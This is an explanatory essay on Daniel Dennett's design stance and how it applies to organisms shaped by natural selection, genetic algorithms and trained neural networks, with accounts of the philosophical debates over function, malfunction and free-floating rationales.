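# The design stance toward things shaped by selection rather than by a designer

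## The three stances, natural selection and the training of networks

The design stance is a strategy for predicting what a thing will do from what the thing, or each of its parts, is designed to do. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett introduced it in *Intentional Systems* (1971) as one of three strategies. The others are the physical stance, which predicts from the laws of nature, and the intentional stance, which predicts from beliefs and goals. Dennett applied the design stance to machines, and also to plants, animals and their organs, which natural selection shaped without a designer. Artificial neural networks are a newer and more awkward case, because engineers write the procedure that trains a network but do not design the inner workings it produces.

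### One alarm clock, three predictions

Almost anyone can tell from a glance at an alarm clock when it will ring. They need only assume that it is meant to ring at the time shown on the alarm dial, and that it works. As Dennett (1981) pointed out in *True Believers*, they need not know whether a spring, a battery or sunlight drives the clock, or whether it contains brass wheels or silicon chips. Predicting from the design stance in this way saves nearly all the work of finding out what is inside.

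Someone taking the physical stance would measure the tension of the particular clock's spring, the friction in its bearings and the temperature of the room, then use the laws of physics to calculate when the hammer will strike the bell. Dennett holds that this method always works in principle. It is seldom practical for anything complicated, but people use everyday versions of it, as when a cook predicts what will happen to a pot left too long on the burner.

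The design stance can be more or less detailed. To predict how the hands of the clock move relative to each other, one needs a description of the gears, but still not of the metal they are made of. Dennett's example from 1971 is a radio engineer's wiring diagram, in which every resistor and capacitor has a task. The engineer predicts what the circuit will do by assuming that each element performs its task, and the prediction can fail if one doesn't. If the clock has a flat battery or a broken spring, or someone pumps it full of liquid helium, we can no longer predict what it will do from its design and have to go back to physics. Dennett thought that only the physical stance can predict a malfunction, except where a manufacturer has designed a device to fail after a certain time.

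The intentional stance treats a thing as a rational agent. One works out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will do whatever best serves those wants. One might say that the clock wants to wake its owner at seven and believes that the time is whatever its dial shows, so it will ring when the dial shows seven. This prediction is correct, but the design stance had already given it. Dennett made a similar point about a lectern. We could say that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, and so predict that it will stay put, but we already knew that it would.

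By 1971, Dennett wrote, the best chess programs had become too complex for even their designers to predict their moves from the program. An opponent did better to work out the best move, given the rules and the aim of checkmate, and expect the computer to play it. This intentional-stance prediction takes far less work than a design-stance prediction, but it assumes that the program is well designed as well as that the machine will not break down. It therefore fails when a flaw in the program leads a working machine to play a bad move, which can be predicted only by going back to the program.

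In *The Design Stance and Its Artefacts*, Vermaas, Carrara and colleagues (2010) describe how people move between the stances. For efficiency, people go from predicting by physics to predicting by design, and then by beliefs and goals. They move back when the predictions turn out to be inaccurate. (The paper also splits the design stance in two, according to whether the predictor assumes that an agent designed the thing.) Nobody has to settle beforehand whether the thing really has a design or really has beliefs. Dennett did insist that although anyone is free to adopt a stance, how well it then predicts is an objective fact that does not depend on who adopts it.

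### Natural selection and genetic algorithms

Dennett counts kidneys, hearts and stamens among the things that behave predictably from the design stance, although, unlike the clock, they had no manufacturer. He had already appealed to natural selection in his 1971 paper, to support predictions from the intentional stance. There he imagined a distant planet where unfamiliar things move about and multiply, and asked whether a visitor could predict their behaviour from beliefs and desires. A visitor who has reason to think that natural selection has been at work there can assume that these creatures are well designed, in the sense that they respond to common events around them in ways that generally help them survive and propagate. The visitor can then work out which goals and information would serve such creatures, and ascribe desires and beliefs to match. There are reasons for the creatures'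 features, although no one ever had those reasons in mind. The assumption of good design rests on the process that produced the creatures, so the details of that process matter.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* follows the biologist Richard Lewontin in listing three ingredients of natural selection: members of a population differ from one another, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring tend to resemble their parents in these respects. In an example of Darwin's, wolves with longer legs run faster, catch more prey and leave more cubs, which also have long legs. Over many generations, long legs spread through the population.

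A simple model puts numbers on this. Take a gene with two versions, *A* and *a*, of which each animal carries two copies. Let *p* be the share of *A* among all copies in the population and *q* the share of *a*. Let *w*<sub>D</sub>, *w*<sub>H</sub> and *w*<sub>R</sub> be the fitness of animals with two, one and no copies of *A*. The share of *A* in the next generation is then

*p*′ = (*w*<sub>D</sub>*p*² + *w*<sub>H</sub>*pq*) / (*w*<sub>D</sub>*p*² + 2*w*<sub>H</sub>*pq* + *w*<sub>R</sub>*q*²)

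If *A* starts at 10 per cent and the three fitnesses are 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0, the formula gives 0.111/1.02, or about 10.9 per cent. A small advantage that persists for enough generations brings *A* close to 100 per cent. The formula does not include any future state as a goal.

Variation, heredity and differences in fitness do not guarantee change. If animals with one copy of each version of a gene are the fittest, the population can settle at a stable mixture of both versions even though selection continues. The encyclopedia also lists cases where a population changes without all three ingredients, such as when one variant breeds twice as fast as another but has the same number of offspring. Still, Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, finds these three ingredients at the core of the usual summaries. None of them has to involve genes or even living things.

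A computer can therefore run the same loop. The computer scientist John Holland first described genetic algorithms, the best-known way of doing so, in the 1960s. In the simple version that Mitchell (1995), in *Genetic Algorithms*, gives, each candidate solution to a problem is a string of ones and zeros, and a formula called the fitness function gives every string a score. The program then goes through these steps:

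1. Generate a population of random strings.
2. Compute the fitness of each string.
3. Pick pairs of parents at random, with better odds for fitter strings.
4. With some probability, cut both parents at the same random point and exchange the ends. Cut after the third digit, 10000100 and 11111111 produce 10011111 and 11100100.
5. Flip an occasional digit at random.
6. Once there are enough offspring, replace the old population with them and return to step 2.

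In one of Mitchell's examples, a robot has to cross a room full of obstacles to reach an exit. Two digits encode a move (forward, backward, left or right), so a string of 200 digits encodes a route of 100 moves. The programmer writes a rule that gives a string higher fitness the closer the robot ends up to the exit, but does not write the route itself. A run typically lasts 50 to 500 generations or more, and runs that start from different random numbers generally differ in their details.

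Genetic algorithms differ from natural selection in that a person usually sets the goal. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, write that a fitness function expresses the researcher's goal, much as a horse breeder's choice of the fastest animals expresses the breeder's. (Some researchers do without a fitness function and let programs compete for memory or processor time, which is closer to evolution in the wild.) The researcher who sets the goal does not devise the solution and may not have expected it. Lehman and colleagues collected 32 anecdotes in which the outcome surprised the researchers. In one group of these, the fitness function rewarded something other than what its author thought it did.

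### How a network is trained

Mitchell puts genetic algorithms and neural networks in the same tradition. In both, programmers write simple rules and let complex behaviour emerge from them, because the behaviour is too complicated to write by hand.

A neural network is a long series of simple arithmetic operations that turns an input, such as a passage of text encoded as numbers, into an output. The output also depends on adjustable numbers called weights, of which a large network has billions. The weights usually start at random values, so the output is useless at first. To train the network, engineers supply a training objective and a set of examples. The training objective is a score that training is set up to lower or raise, and a score to be lowered is called a loss. The range of the examples, together with their frequencies, is called the training distribution.

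The usual method of adjustment is gradient descent, in which a computer repeats the update

*w* ← *w* − *η*∇*L*

Here *w* stands for the weights and *L* for the loss. The gradient ∇*L* has one entry per weight, giving the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. The learning rate *η*, a small number, sets the step size. Because of the minus sign, every weight moves in the direction that lowers the loss.

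A network with a single weight can show how a training step works. Let its output be *w* times its input, and let the only training example pair the input 2 with the desired output 6. The loss is the square of the error. If *w* starts at 1, the output is 2, the error is −4 and the loss is 16. The slope of the loss is 2 × 2 × (−4) = −16. With a learning rate of 0.05, the new weight is 1 − 0.05 × (−16) = 1.8. The output rises to 3.6 and the loss drops to 5.76. A second step takes the weight to 2.28 and the loss to about 2.07, and further steps bring the weight closer to 3, where the loss is zero. The person who set this up chose the example, the loss and the learning rate, but did not set the weight to 3. Anybody could have worked out that value in advance, but nobody can do the same for a network with billions of weights.

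In practice, the computer averages the errors over a batch of examples before it updates the weights, because updating after each example may make them fluctuate (Wollowski, 2024, *Large Language Models*).

Language models, the networks behind chatbots, get most of their training from predicting the next word of existing text (strictly, the next token, which may be only part of a word). In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a model receives the words "So long and thanks for" and assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". The standard loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that came next. If that word was "all", the loss is 0.82; if it was "the", 1.11. Gradient descent changes the weights to make the word in the text slightly more probable, and this stage of training,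 called pretraining, repeats the process over a vast quantity of writing. The loss measures only next-word prediction, but a model can lower it by learning other things. Some arithmetic helps it complete "The square root of 4 is", and knowing that Virginia Woolf wrote *A Room of One's Own* helps it complete a sentence about who wrote the book.

To write text, the computer draws a word from the model's probabilities, adds it to the passage and runs the model again. A model fresh from pretraining will continue a document and is not reliable at answering a request, so developers train it further, usually in several ways:

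- In instruction tuning, the model trains on questions and commands paired with suitable responses. The objective is still to predict the next word, and what changes is the training distribution.
- In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's answers, a second network learns to predict their judgements, and the language model trains to produce answers that the second network scores highly.
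- In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the score comes from a check that a computer can carry out, for example whether the answer to a mathematical problem is right.

The RLHF Book's *Lecture 1* roughly divides training by what each stage contributes. Pretraining builds a model's knowledge and fluency, and instruction tuning teaches it to reply in a question-and-answer format. Training on human preferences then adjusts whole responses, whereas next-word training works on one word at a time, and training with verifiable rewards improves performance on questions with checkable answers. A finished chatbot has therefore been trained on more than one objective and more than one distribution of data.

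### Two senses of "function"

The word "function" has two meanings in this subject that are easily confused. In mathematics, a function assigns an output to each input. A language model computes a function in this sense, taking a passage and returning a probability for every possible next word. In biology and engineering, a thing's function is what it is for, as a heart is for pumping blood. Dennett meant this second sense when he explained that design-stance predictions rely on a notion of function that is "purpose-relative or teleological".

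The word "function" can mean a mapping or a purpose, and a thing can have either without the other. A network with random weights computes a mapping that isn't for anything. A stopped clock is still for telling the time, though its hands always show the same hour. It is clearer to call the mapping that trained weights compute the "learned function", and to use "purpose" or "role" for what something is for.

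The confusion turns up in talk about language models. The forum post *Making the “stance” explicit* discusses the remark that GPT, OpenAI's series of language models, "is just a text predictor". The post accepts this as a statement from the design stance, since developers did make the model to predict text. But the word "just" adds the claim that no other way of understanding the model is worth trying. Elsewhere the post describes AI systems as "designed" and immediately corrects this to "trained".

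What exactly "designed to" refers to hardly matters for an alarm clock, but it does for a trained network. The clock's maker wanted it to ring at the set time and chose the gears to make it do so, so the maker's aim, the plan and the mechanism all lead to the same prediction. The engineers who train a network write the objective and choose the data, but gradient descent finds the solution, which the engineers may be unable to interpret afterwards.

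In another of Jurafsky and Martin's examples, a model that often meets sentences like "The professor said that he" may come to associate professors only with male pronouns. Suppose we want to predict which pronoun a pretrained model will choose for a professor called Maria. The training objective is to give high probability to the next word, which favours no pronoun until we know something about the text. The training distribution is more informative, but "professor" may mostly occur with "he" and "Maria" with "she", and then we need to know how the two associations combine. The learned function determines the pronoun, but if we treat it as the design, the model can never malfunction, because whatever it does is by definition what its weights compute, whereas a clock that rings at the wrong time has malfunctioned. If "what it was designed to do" is to support predictions about a trained network,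 it has to refer to the objective, the data, the learned function or some combination of them, and it is not obvious which.

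## Two things that "predicting from design" can mean

The phrase "designed to" was ambiguous long before anyone applied it to neural networks. Someone who predicts from design may or may not assume that an agent designed the thing, and may start from either what the thing is supposed to achieve or how it is supposed to work inside. Dennett leaves both questions open in his writings, and several objections to the design stance depend on how one answers them.

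### Inferring purpose from what a thing would be good at

Dennett (1990), in *The Interpretation of Texts, People and Other Artifacts*, argued that the inventor of a device has no final say over what it is for. He starts from literary criticism, where William Wimsatt and Monroe Beardsley had called it a fallacy to settle the meaning of a poem by asking what the poet intended. Dennett thinks the same holds for machines. Someone may try to build a new kind of alarm clock and produce something that is at best a paperweight. Alan Turing and John von Neumann, pioneers of the computer, might have rejected word processing as a use for their machine, but it does that job very well.

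Dennett advises working out what the thing would be good at. The Antikythera mechanism, an assembly of bronze gears from ancient Greece, turned up in a shipwreck in 1900. It might have been a clock, or the machinery of a moving statue. Calculations of how fast its wheels turned showed that it would have accurately represented the planets' motions as astronomers of the time understood them. Dennett concludes that it was almost certainly an orrery, a mechanical model of the heavens, because it would have been a good one.

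The builders of Gothic cathedrals used a device called a cerce to build vaults. The architectural historian Viollet-le-Duc thought it was a movable piece of staging. John Fitchen, a later historian, argued that it would have been too weak for this when extended and would have left irregularities that the vaults don't have. He concluded that the cerce was only an adjustable template, and supported this by working out a better way the builders could have held up the unfinished stonework.

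Things can also change their purpose. People now buy sad-irons, which are old, heavy flat-irons, to use as doorstops or bookends. Dennett points out that they are much better at this than at ironing, at least compared with modern irons. An obsolete mainframe computer makes a good anchor for a boat mooring. The current user doesn't settle what a thing is for either, since users can be wrong about what it does well, and what is useful can change quickly. Dennett holds that there need not be a single right answer to what a thing is for, and that we describe a device's function more reliably if we ignore the records of its research and development.

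These examples do not all support the same conclusion. The doorstop's fitness for a task overrides its maker's intention, whereas the Antikythera mechanism's fitness for a task is evidence of its maker's intention. A critic who thought that intentions settle everything could accept the argument about the mechanism unchanged. That argument even relies on what the maker believed, because the mechanism is accurate only by the astronomy of its time.

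### With or without a designer

Vermaas and colleagues find a similar tension across Dennett's work. In 1990 Dennett treated designers' intentions as irrelevant to what an artefact is for. Elsewhere he describes reverse engineering, in which engineers analyse a finished product to learn how it works, as reconstructing the reasons its makers had, and he writes of "Mother Nature" as the designer of organisms. Because of this tension, Vermaas and colleagues split the design stance in two.

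In the teleological design stance, the predictor assigns a purpose to the thing and roles to its parts, without assuming anything about what any other agent had in mind. Suppose a gas tank explodes and investigators trace the explosion to a spark from an electrical switch. They can say the switch functioned as a detonator, although nobody designed it to be one.

In the intentional designer stance, the predictor assumes that another agent gave the thing its purpose and its parts their roles, and treats that agent as rational, with beliefs and goals. For example, European customers are often puzzled by a website that asks for their state as well as their country. The question makes sense once they assume that the site's designer expected customers to live in a country divided into states.

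With these two in place of one, Vermaas and colleagues rank four stances by how much each assumes, from least to most:

1. The physical stance assumes that the thing has a physical structure and obeys the laws of physics.
2. The teleological design stance adds that the thing has a purpose, which its parts serve.
3. The intentional stance assumes that the thing is itself an agent, which acts rationally on its beliefs.
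4. The intentional designer stance assumes that the thing has a purpose and parts that serve it, that a second entity designed it, and that this second entity is a rational agent.

The ranking is less tidy than it looks because the intentional designer stance does not include the intentional stance towards the same object. Someone who infers a doorbell's purpose from its designer's goals does not suppose that the doorbell has beliefs. The intentional designer stance requires more assumptions because it adds a designer and makes claims about the designer's mind.

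People also don't move through the stances in this order. When a prediction from the teleological design stance fails, the predictor can go back to physics or ask what a designer with different knowledge might have had in mind. Vermaas and colleagues suggest considering the designer first if another purpose would fit both the thing's behaviour and what its designer probably knew. When the two design stances predict equally well, the teleological one takes less work.

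Malena León and Diego Lawler (2019) deny that Dennett was inconsistent. In *La hermenéutica artefactual de Daniel Dennett*, they argue that the engineer whose reasons we reconstruct is hypothetical. Some literary theorists hold that a text means what we could reasonably take an imagined author to have intended, whatever the real author had in mind. Similarly, imagining an intelligent designer can be a good way to find out what a device does well, even if no such designer existed.

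This is a fair reading of Dennett, but we still need the distinction. An imagined designer who chose the best solution would not ask a Dane for a state. To predict that the website will include this question, we have to give the imagined designer the real designer's mistaken expectations, which means relying on facts about a real person's mind.

### The specification and the mechanism

The philosopher Ruth Millikan, in *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, noticed a different ambiguity. If we believe that the object on the ceiling is a smoke alarm, we can predict that it will sound when there is smoke, without any idea of what is inside. But it would be rash to predict that a chess computer will win just because its makers designed it to win. To predict reasonably, we need to know something about how they meant it to win. At a minimum, we need to know that they meant it to use legal moves, and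 we could learn much more from the program.

Millikan accepts both kinds of prediction as uses of the design stance. One starts from the specification (Millikan's "specs"), for example that a clock shows the correct time. The other starts from how the thing is supposed to work, for example how the clock's wheels should engage. Millikan compares the specification to the first level of analysis in David Marr's theory of vision, which describes the task vision performs and leaves the method to other levels.

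The two kinds of prediction can fail for different reasons. A prediction from the specification assumes that the designers found a way to do what they intended and that the device is in working order, while a prediction from the mechanism assumes only that the parts work as planned. Baker (2009), in *The Metaphysics of Malfunction*, mentions the Pinto, a car whose design was defective because its petrol tank exploded on impact. Nobody would have predicted this from the car's purpose, but an engineer with the drawings might have.

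Knowing the mechanism also helps in situations the specification does not cover. Many smoke alarms detect light scattered by particles in the air. Someone who knows this can predict that steam from a shower may set one off, which does not follow from the alarm's purpose alone.

A description of how a thing is supposed to work is easily mistaken for a description of how it does work. The philosopher Robert Cummins introduced a kind of functional analysis that explains what a whole system can do by the simpler things its parts can do, with no reference to purpose. Millikan disagrees that circuit diagrams are examples of it, though they look like they are. Manufacturers include a circuit diagram with a clothes dryer so that a repairer can see how the dryer should work if it stops working that way. Predicting from the diagram is therefore using the design stance, while predicting from measurements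 of the circuits in one's own dryer is not, because the measurements describe a faulty dryer just as well as a sound one.

### Batteries or prayer jars?

Krist Vaesen and Melissa van Amerongen criticised Dennett's account of artefacts in 2008. They read it both as a claim that people do infer what an artefact is for from what it is good at, and as a claim that they should.

They cited psychological experiments against the descriptive claim, some of which León and Lawler describe. In one, by Deborah Kelemen, participants heard about someone who built a device to stretch clothes that a washing machine had shrunk. The inventor later gave the device to a friend, who regularly used it for back stretches. Most participants still said that it was for stretching clothes. In another, by Sergio Chaigneau, an inventor tried to make a mop by fixing strips of nylon to a pole. Participants were unwilling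 to call the result a mop, because nylon does not soak up water.

Of the mop and clothes-stretcher results, only the first favours Dennett. Vaesen and van Amerongen argued that they did not need to choose between the two. Even the psychologists who give most weight to physical properties and current use accept that the designer's intention has some influence, so people do not reason from fitness alone. León and Lawler reply that Dennett was picking out the part of everyday practice that works well and never meant to describe all of it. If so, the experiments do little to undermine his account, but it must still correctly identify which part works well.

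The case of the "Babylonian batteries" challenges the normative claim. Orfila (2026) reports that excavations at Khujut Rabu, near Baghdad, uncovered unglazed clay vessels in 1936, containing an iron rod and a copper cylinder sealed with bitumen. Wilhelm König, then director of the Iraq National Museum, suggested that they might have been electric cells. Vaesen and van Amerongen argue against Dennett that if we should infer purposes from fitness alone, we should conclude that the vessels were for producing electricity, since they contain what a battery needs. But this conclusion is controversial, and a rival hypothesis is that they held sacred scrolls. Copper and iron serve no practical purpose in a scroll container, so their presence makes sense only if we know that the makers believed the metals would protect the scrolls from divine terror. We therefore sometimes need to know the makers'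 beliefs to find out what an artefact was for.

The debate about the jars continues. In *The Baghdad Battery*, Bazes (2026) asks, much as Fitchen did about the cerce, which hypothesis accounts for every part. Earlier reconstructions of the battery used only the copper and iron and gave about 0.4 volts. They left the porous clay and the tin solder on the copper cylinder unexplained. Bazes filled the jar with lye and found that the solder, the lye and the air outside the porous clay formed another cell of more than 1.1 volts. Together the two cells gave over 1.4 volts, enough to raise bubbles on a copper plate in salt water and etch it overnight.

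The experiment shows that such a jar can be a fairly good battery, but not that anybody filled one with lye. Vice's *Is This 2000 Year Old Artifact Actually a Battery* reports a reply from the archaeologist William Hafford, who thinks the object looks more like a sacred prayer jar. Hafford notes that similar jars contain several copper vessels each, too many to work electrically. This is also an argument from fitness, because it treats the fact that those jars would have been bad batteries as evidence against the battery hypothesis. Bazes suggests that worshippers may have used the current to visibly corrode written prayers, as a sign that some unseen force had accepted them. So even someone who is sure the jar was a battery has to consider what its makers believed to say what it was for.

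Splitting the design stance in two answers this objection by accepting most of it. If the teleological design stance gives a doubtful answer about the jars, archaeologists can turn to the intentional designer stance. Dennett's advice to ignore the maker's side of the story fails, at least for anyone who wants to know what people did with an object in the past. León and Lawler suggest that Dennett could say the jars were in some sense batteries, although the people who kept scrolls in them did not know it. They admit that this makes an artefact's function very remote from anything people do with it, and they regard that as a weakness. Whether the maker's beliefs matter depends on what one wants to predict. They are irrelevant to predicting what voltage a jar of lye will give, but they matter for predicting what excavators will find in the next jar.

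### Malfunction without intentions

The philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker raised a harder problem in 1987. The design stance works only if the thing is not malfunctioning, so anyone who uses it needs a way to distinguish working from malfunctioning. Baker later defined an artefact's malfunction as a failure to perform its intended function when a competent operator tries to use it in the conditions it was designed for. The function must also be physically possible. A car without petrol is therefore not malfunctioning, and neither is a perpetual motion machine that comes to rest. On this definition, whether a hammer has malfunctioned depends on what someone intended it to do, not only on how its particles are arranged.

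Baker then asks whether malfunction in organisms also depends on intentions. As Vermaas and colleagues set it out, the dilemma is this:

- If it does, then nobody can apply the design stance to a kidney without relying on the intentional stance. That conflicts with Dennett's view that natural selection produced the design of organisms, and in Baker's words "the design level tends to collapse into the intentional."
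- If it does not, then organisms and artefacts need different treatment, although Dennett wants to treat them alike. One could treat them alike by making malfunction independent of intentions in both, but then the design stance tends to collapse into the physical stance.

This was part of a wider complaint for Baker, whose 1987 book *Saving Belief* has a chapter on Dennett. An article based on it, *Instrumental Intentionality* (1988), argues that Dennett's official theory conflicts with how he actually uses its main concepts.

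Vermaas and colleagues concede that their split does not resolve the dilemma. They intend both design stances to cover organisms as well as artefacts, so Baker can raise it against each. The teleological design stance needs no designer, but it still faces the first option because its purposes come from the predictor. This follows from the philosopher John Searle's idea, which Vermaas and colleagues adopt, that functions are always functions for someone. A diseased heart malfunctions only relative to a purpose, such as survival, that a biologist has assigned to it. Millikan would reject this, because on Millikan's view the history of selection determines what a heart is for.

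### Does design require a mind?

Jerry Fodor and Matthew Ratcliffe objected to the direction of Dennett's explanation. Dennett wants to explain how minds come to have beliefs and goals by saying that natural selection designed them. In *Deconstructing Dennett Darwin* (1996), Fodor replies that this is circular. Order can arise without anyone intending it, but "design" means something a designer produced, and a designer already has beliefs and goals. Fodor's point is about the concept of design and does not depend on whether God exists. Dennett replied in the same issue of the journal with *Granny Versus Mother Nature* (1996).

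In 2001 Ratcliffe reached a similar conclusion from biology. Biologists need the concepts of function and adaptation, and on Dennett's account they get them by treating Mother Nature as a designer, which means taking the intentional stance towards it. So only someone who already uses the intentional stance can see design in nature, and the design stance derives from the intentional stance.

Vermaas and colleagues answer that this is true of the intentional designer stance, which includes a designer by definition. It need not be true of the teleological design stance. Investigators who call a switch a detonator do not imagine that someone planned the explosion, and a biologist can assign a role to a kidney without imagining that Mother Nature designed it.

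This is a good answer if the design stance is only a method of prediction, because the method requires no mind besides the predictor's. It is a weaker answer to Fodor, who was criticizing an explanation of where minds come from. If the purposes in the teleological design stance come from the person using it, they cannot explain how people with purposes came to exist. To meet that objection, Dennett needs reasons in nature that do not depend on anyone assigning them.

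Millikan holds the reverse, that the intentional stance rests on the design stance. Suppose we can see one corner of a sheet of paper, and the ink marks on it match the streets around a friend's house in Stockholm. We would expect the hidden part to match the rest of Stockholm only if we thought someone had drawn a map, because an accidental match would give us no reason to expect more. Millikan thinks rational behaviour is similar. An animal that has behaved rationally so far will probably continue to do so if natural selection designed it to be rational, but if its past behaviour was a fluke, we would be foolish to rely on it continuing.

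Vermaas and colleagues think they can accommodate Millikan too, by saying that the intentional stance presupposes only the teleological design stance. But in Millikan's argument, the thing's history justifies the prediction, and a purpose that the predictor has merely assigned does not. Calling the switch a detonator gives us no reason to expect it to detonate anything else. Vermaas and colleagues can do without a designer, but they still need to explain why a thing with an assigned purpose should go on serving it.

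### Where a trained network fits

The two distinctions are independent, so together they give four ways of predicting from design. The table has an example of each.

| | From what the thing is for | From how it is supposed to work |
|---|---|---|
| **No designing agent assumed** | A heart will pump blood. | A heart valve will close and stop blood from flowing back. |
| **Purposes read off a designer's beliefs and goals** | A smoke alarm will sound when there is smoke. | A dryer will respond to its dials as the circuit diagram shows. |

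Part of a trained network belongs in the bottom row. The engineers who make a chatbot want it to answer questions, so we can predict that it will answer a question instead of adding more questions to the list. They also designed some of its workings, such as the layout of the network, but they didn't design the weights. We therefore have no diagram showing what each weight is for that could take the dryer's place in the table.

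The top row does not require such a diagram. One can ask what a system would be good at after gradient descent has adjusted it to this objective on these examples, without considering what the engineers wanted. Or one can look inside the network, find a group of weights that seems to track whether a name is usually a man's or a woman's, and predict the model's choice of pronoun by assuming the group will keep doing so. This prediction requires more than a complete account of what the weights compute, because such an account, like measurements of one's own dryer, sets no standard that the weights could fail to meet.

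Vermaas and colleagues also consider an "intentional selector stance", in which the predictor relies on the goals of whoever selected the thing. It applies when someone chooses something for a purpose without having made it, such as a pebble to use as a paperweight. The stance would also suit developers who train several versions of a model and release the one that does best in their tests.

In 1990 Dennett imagined a robot whose design had shifted in response to its environment, in ways its designers had not foreseen and could no longer decipher. He thought the designers' opinions would still be valuable evidence about what the robot meant to do, but that someone who considered the benefits and drawbacks of its current environment might interpret its internal states better. But if a trained network's weights stop changing when training ends, the environment that shaped it is the training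 distribution, which may differ from the environment in which people use it.

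## Reasons that no designer ever held

Dennett holds that purposes in nature come from free-floating rationales. A free-floating rationale is a reason for a feature that no agent ever represented, or had in mind. The short legs of dachshunds, as Dennett noted in 1990, have a represented rationale, because breeders aimed for them. The long legs of Darwin's wolves have a free-floating one, because they help a wolf catch prey but no wolf or breeder chose them for that purpose. If free-floating rationales exist, a biologist can discover what a feature is for without supplying the purpose. Dennett needs this to answer Fodor's charge of circularity.

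### The cuckoo chick

Cuckoos lay their eggs in other birds' nests. When a cuckoo chick hatches, it pushes its host's eggs out of the nest. The reason, according to Dennett's *Darwin's "Strange Inversion of Reasoning"* (2009), is that the chick will get more food. The foster parents can bring only so much, and any chicks of their own would take a share.

A newly hatched cuckoo chick does not know why its routine works. Dennett writes that it has no "Need to Know", because it can benefit from the routine without understanding it. Its parents need not know the reason either, and natural selection cannot know anything.

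Someone who has watched cuckoo chicks push out eggs can predict that the next one will do the same, but knowing how the habit benefits the chick allows more predictions. Host chicks that have already hatched also compete for food, so we should expect the cuckoo to push them out too if it is strong enough. We should expect it to do so early, since it loses food every day it shares the nest. If the foster parents of some other parasitic bird brought so much extra food to a crowded nest that a lone chick would do worse, we should not expect that bird's chicks to have the habit.

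We could also test whether the chick has the reason in mind by putting a pebble in the nest. In an ordinary nest, a chick that understood what it was doing would behave the same as one with a simple routine for getting rid of round objects. The first chick would leave the pebble alone, because pebbles don't eat, but the second might push it out along with the eggs.

### The argument for free-floating rationales

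With the cuckoo as the example, Dennett's argument has four steps:

1. Variants differ in success. Among the ancestors of today's cuckoos, chicks that pushed out eggs survived to breed more often than chicks that did not.
2. The difference has an explanation. The chicks that pushed out eggs were not just lucky. They got more food.
3. The explanation has the form of a reason for the feature. It tells us what pushing out eggs is good for, and cuckoos have the habit today because it was good for that.
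4. Nobody need have represented the reason. The explanation mentions chicks, eggs and food, but nobody's thoughts.

The third step is the most open to doubt. When someone shakes a sieve, the large pebbles stay in and the small ones fall through because of their size, but nobody would say that a pebble has a reason for being large. Staying in the sieve does not produce more large pebbles, whereas a successful cuckoo reproduces and passes on its habit, so what the habit achieves helps explain why it exists. In *The Evolution of Articulated Reasons*, Rouse finds this idea in Dennett's later work, where the cycle of reproduction marks the change from structures that merely persist to structures that have a purpose.

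*In Search of Dennett's Free-Floating Rationales* (Benzon, 2015) quotes and criticises a 2014 essay in which Dennett returned to the subject. Dennett distinguishes "how come?", which asks for a causal history, from "what for?", which asks for a reason. In his account, the lifeless world had causes but no reasons, and natural selection produced things about which one can ask both questions. Some readers suspected him of conjuring up ghosts. He replied that free-floating rationales are no more ghostly than numbers or centres of gravity, and that asteroids had centres of gravity before there were physicists to calculate them.

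This comparison shows how a reason could exist before anyone thought of it, but it makes reasons look more definite than they are. An asteroid has one centre of gravity at any moment. *Natural Selection and Dennett's Stances* (von Bülow 2014) describes a population in which good eyesight once helped mainly in avoiding predators and later mattered more in choosing mates. During the transition, there may be no fact about which was the main reason for good eyesight, or the two may have counted equally. Dennett could accept this, since he denied that there must be a single right answer to what a thing is for.

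### The bird with the broken wing

The term "free-floating rationale" comes from *Intentional Systems in Cognitive Ethology* (1983), in which Dennett recommended that researchers describe animal behaviour in terms of beliefs and goals until they knew more about the mechanisms behind it. One of his examples was a trick found in many species of ground-nesting birds. When a predator comes near the nest, the parent flutters about as if it had a broken wing, and the predator follows it away from the chicks.

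Dennett wrote out what a bird would have to think if it were doing this deliberately. It would have to realise that a predator will soon find its chicks unless something distracts it, and that it cannot defend them once they are found. It would also have to know that the predator will chase an adult bird only if the predator thinks it can catch the bird, and that seeming unable to fly will make the predator think so. Dennett thought it extremely unlikely that any bird reasons like this. More realistically, the bird sees a predator and feels a tremendous urge to perform this display.

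Yet the broken-wing dance deceives predators, and Dennett held that it evolved because it does. When an animal is too simple to have a reason of its own, he wrote, we can pass the reason "from the individual to the evolving genotype". Von Bülow shows how to state the reason without imagining anyone's thoughts. A bird that feigns a broken wing looks like easy prey, which can lure the predator away. This helps save the chicks, and so increases the number of offspring the bird leaves. Each step holds only on average, and a biologist could test each one separately.

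Dennett also mentions moths whose wing spots look like eyes. Nobody ever supposed that moths had thought of this, but the spots' deceptive purpose still supports a prediction. Where bats hunt moths and birds do not, we would not expect moths to have eye spots, because a visual trick would not work on bats.

William Benzon accepts the biology but objects to the term, which he calls "a useless reification" because it turns a description into a thing. He is happy to say that birds deceive without knowing it, just as rocks are hard without knowing it. But he thinks the rationale is a concept in the minds of the people who study the bird, and that outside their minds there is just a pattern of interaction between bird, chicks and predator. In *Dan Dennett, "Everybody Talks That Way"* (2015), Benzon adds that the rationale is redundant because, once a biologist has spotted the pattern, adding a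 rationale doesn't improve any predictions.

Whether this is right depends on what the pattern includes. If it is only that certain birds flutter when predators approach, knowing the reason lets us predict more. We would expect the display to work badly against a predator that hunts by smell and never looks up, and natural selection not to maintain it where all the predators were of this kind. If the pattern also includes the advantages and disadvantages that keep the display going, the rationale adds nothing, because those advantages and disadvantages are the rationale. Benzon himself says that explaining the display, as opposed to predicting it, requires considering the advantages and disadvantages of the various behaviours. The remaining disagreement is about whether they need a special name. The name is useful for comparing organisms with artefacts, since somebody may have had the same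 reason in mind when designing an artefact.

### Competence without comprehension

In 2009 Dennett compared two devices for harvesting food from water, the food sieve of a caddis fly larva and a patented lobster trap. The two have similar features for similar reasons. The trap's inventor explained those reasons in the patent application, but the reasons for the sieve's features were not represented anywhere, either in the larva or in the process of natural selection. Dennett adds that some features of lobster traps may have come from centuries of blind trial and error by trap-makers. A single artefact can therefore have both free-floating and represented rationales.

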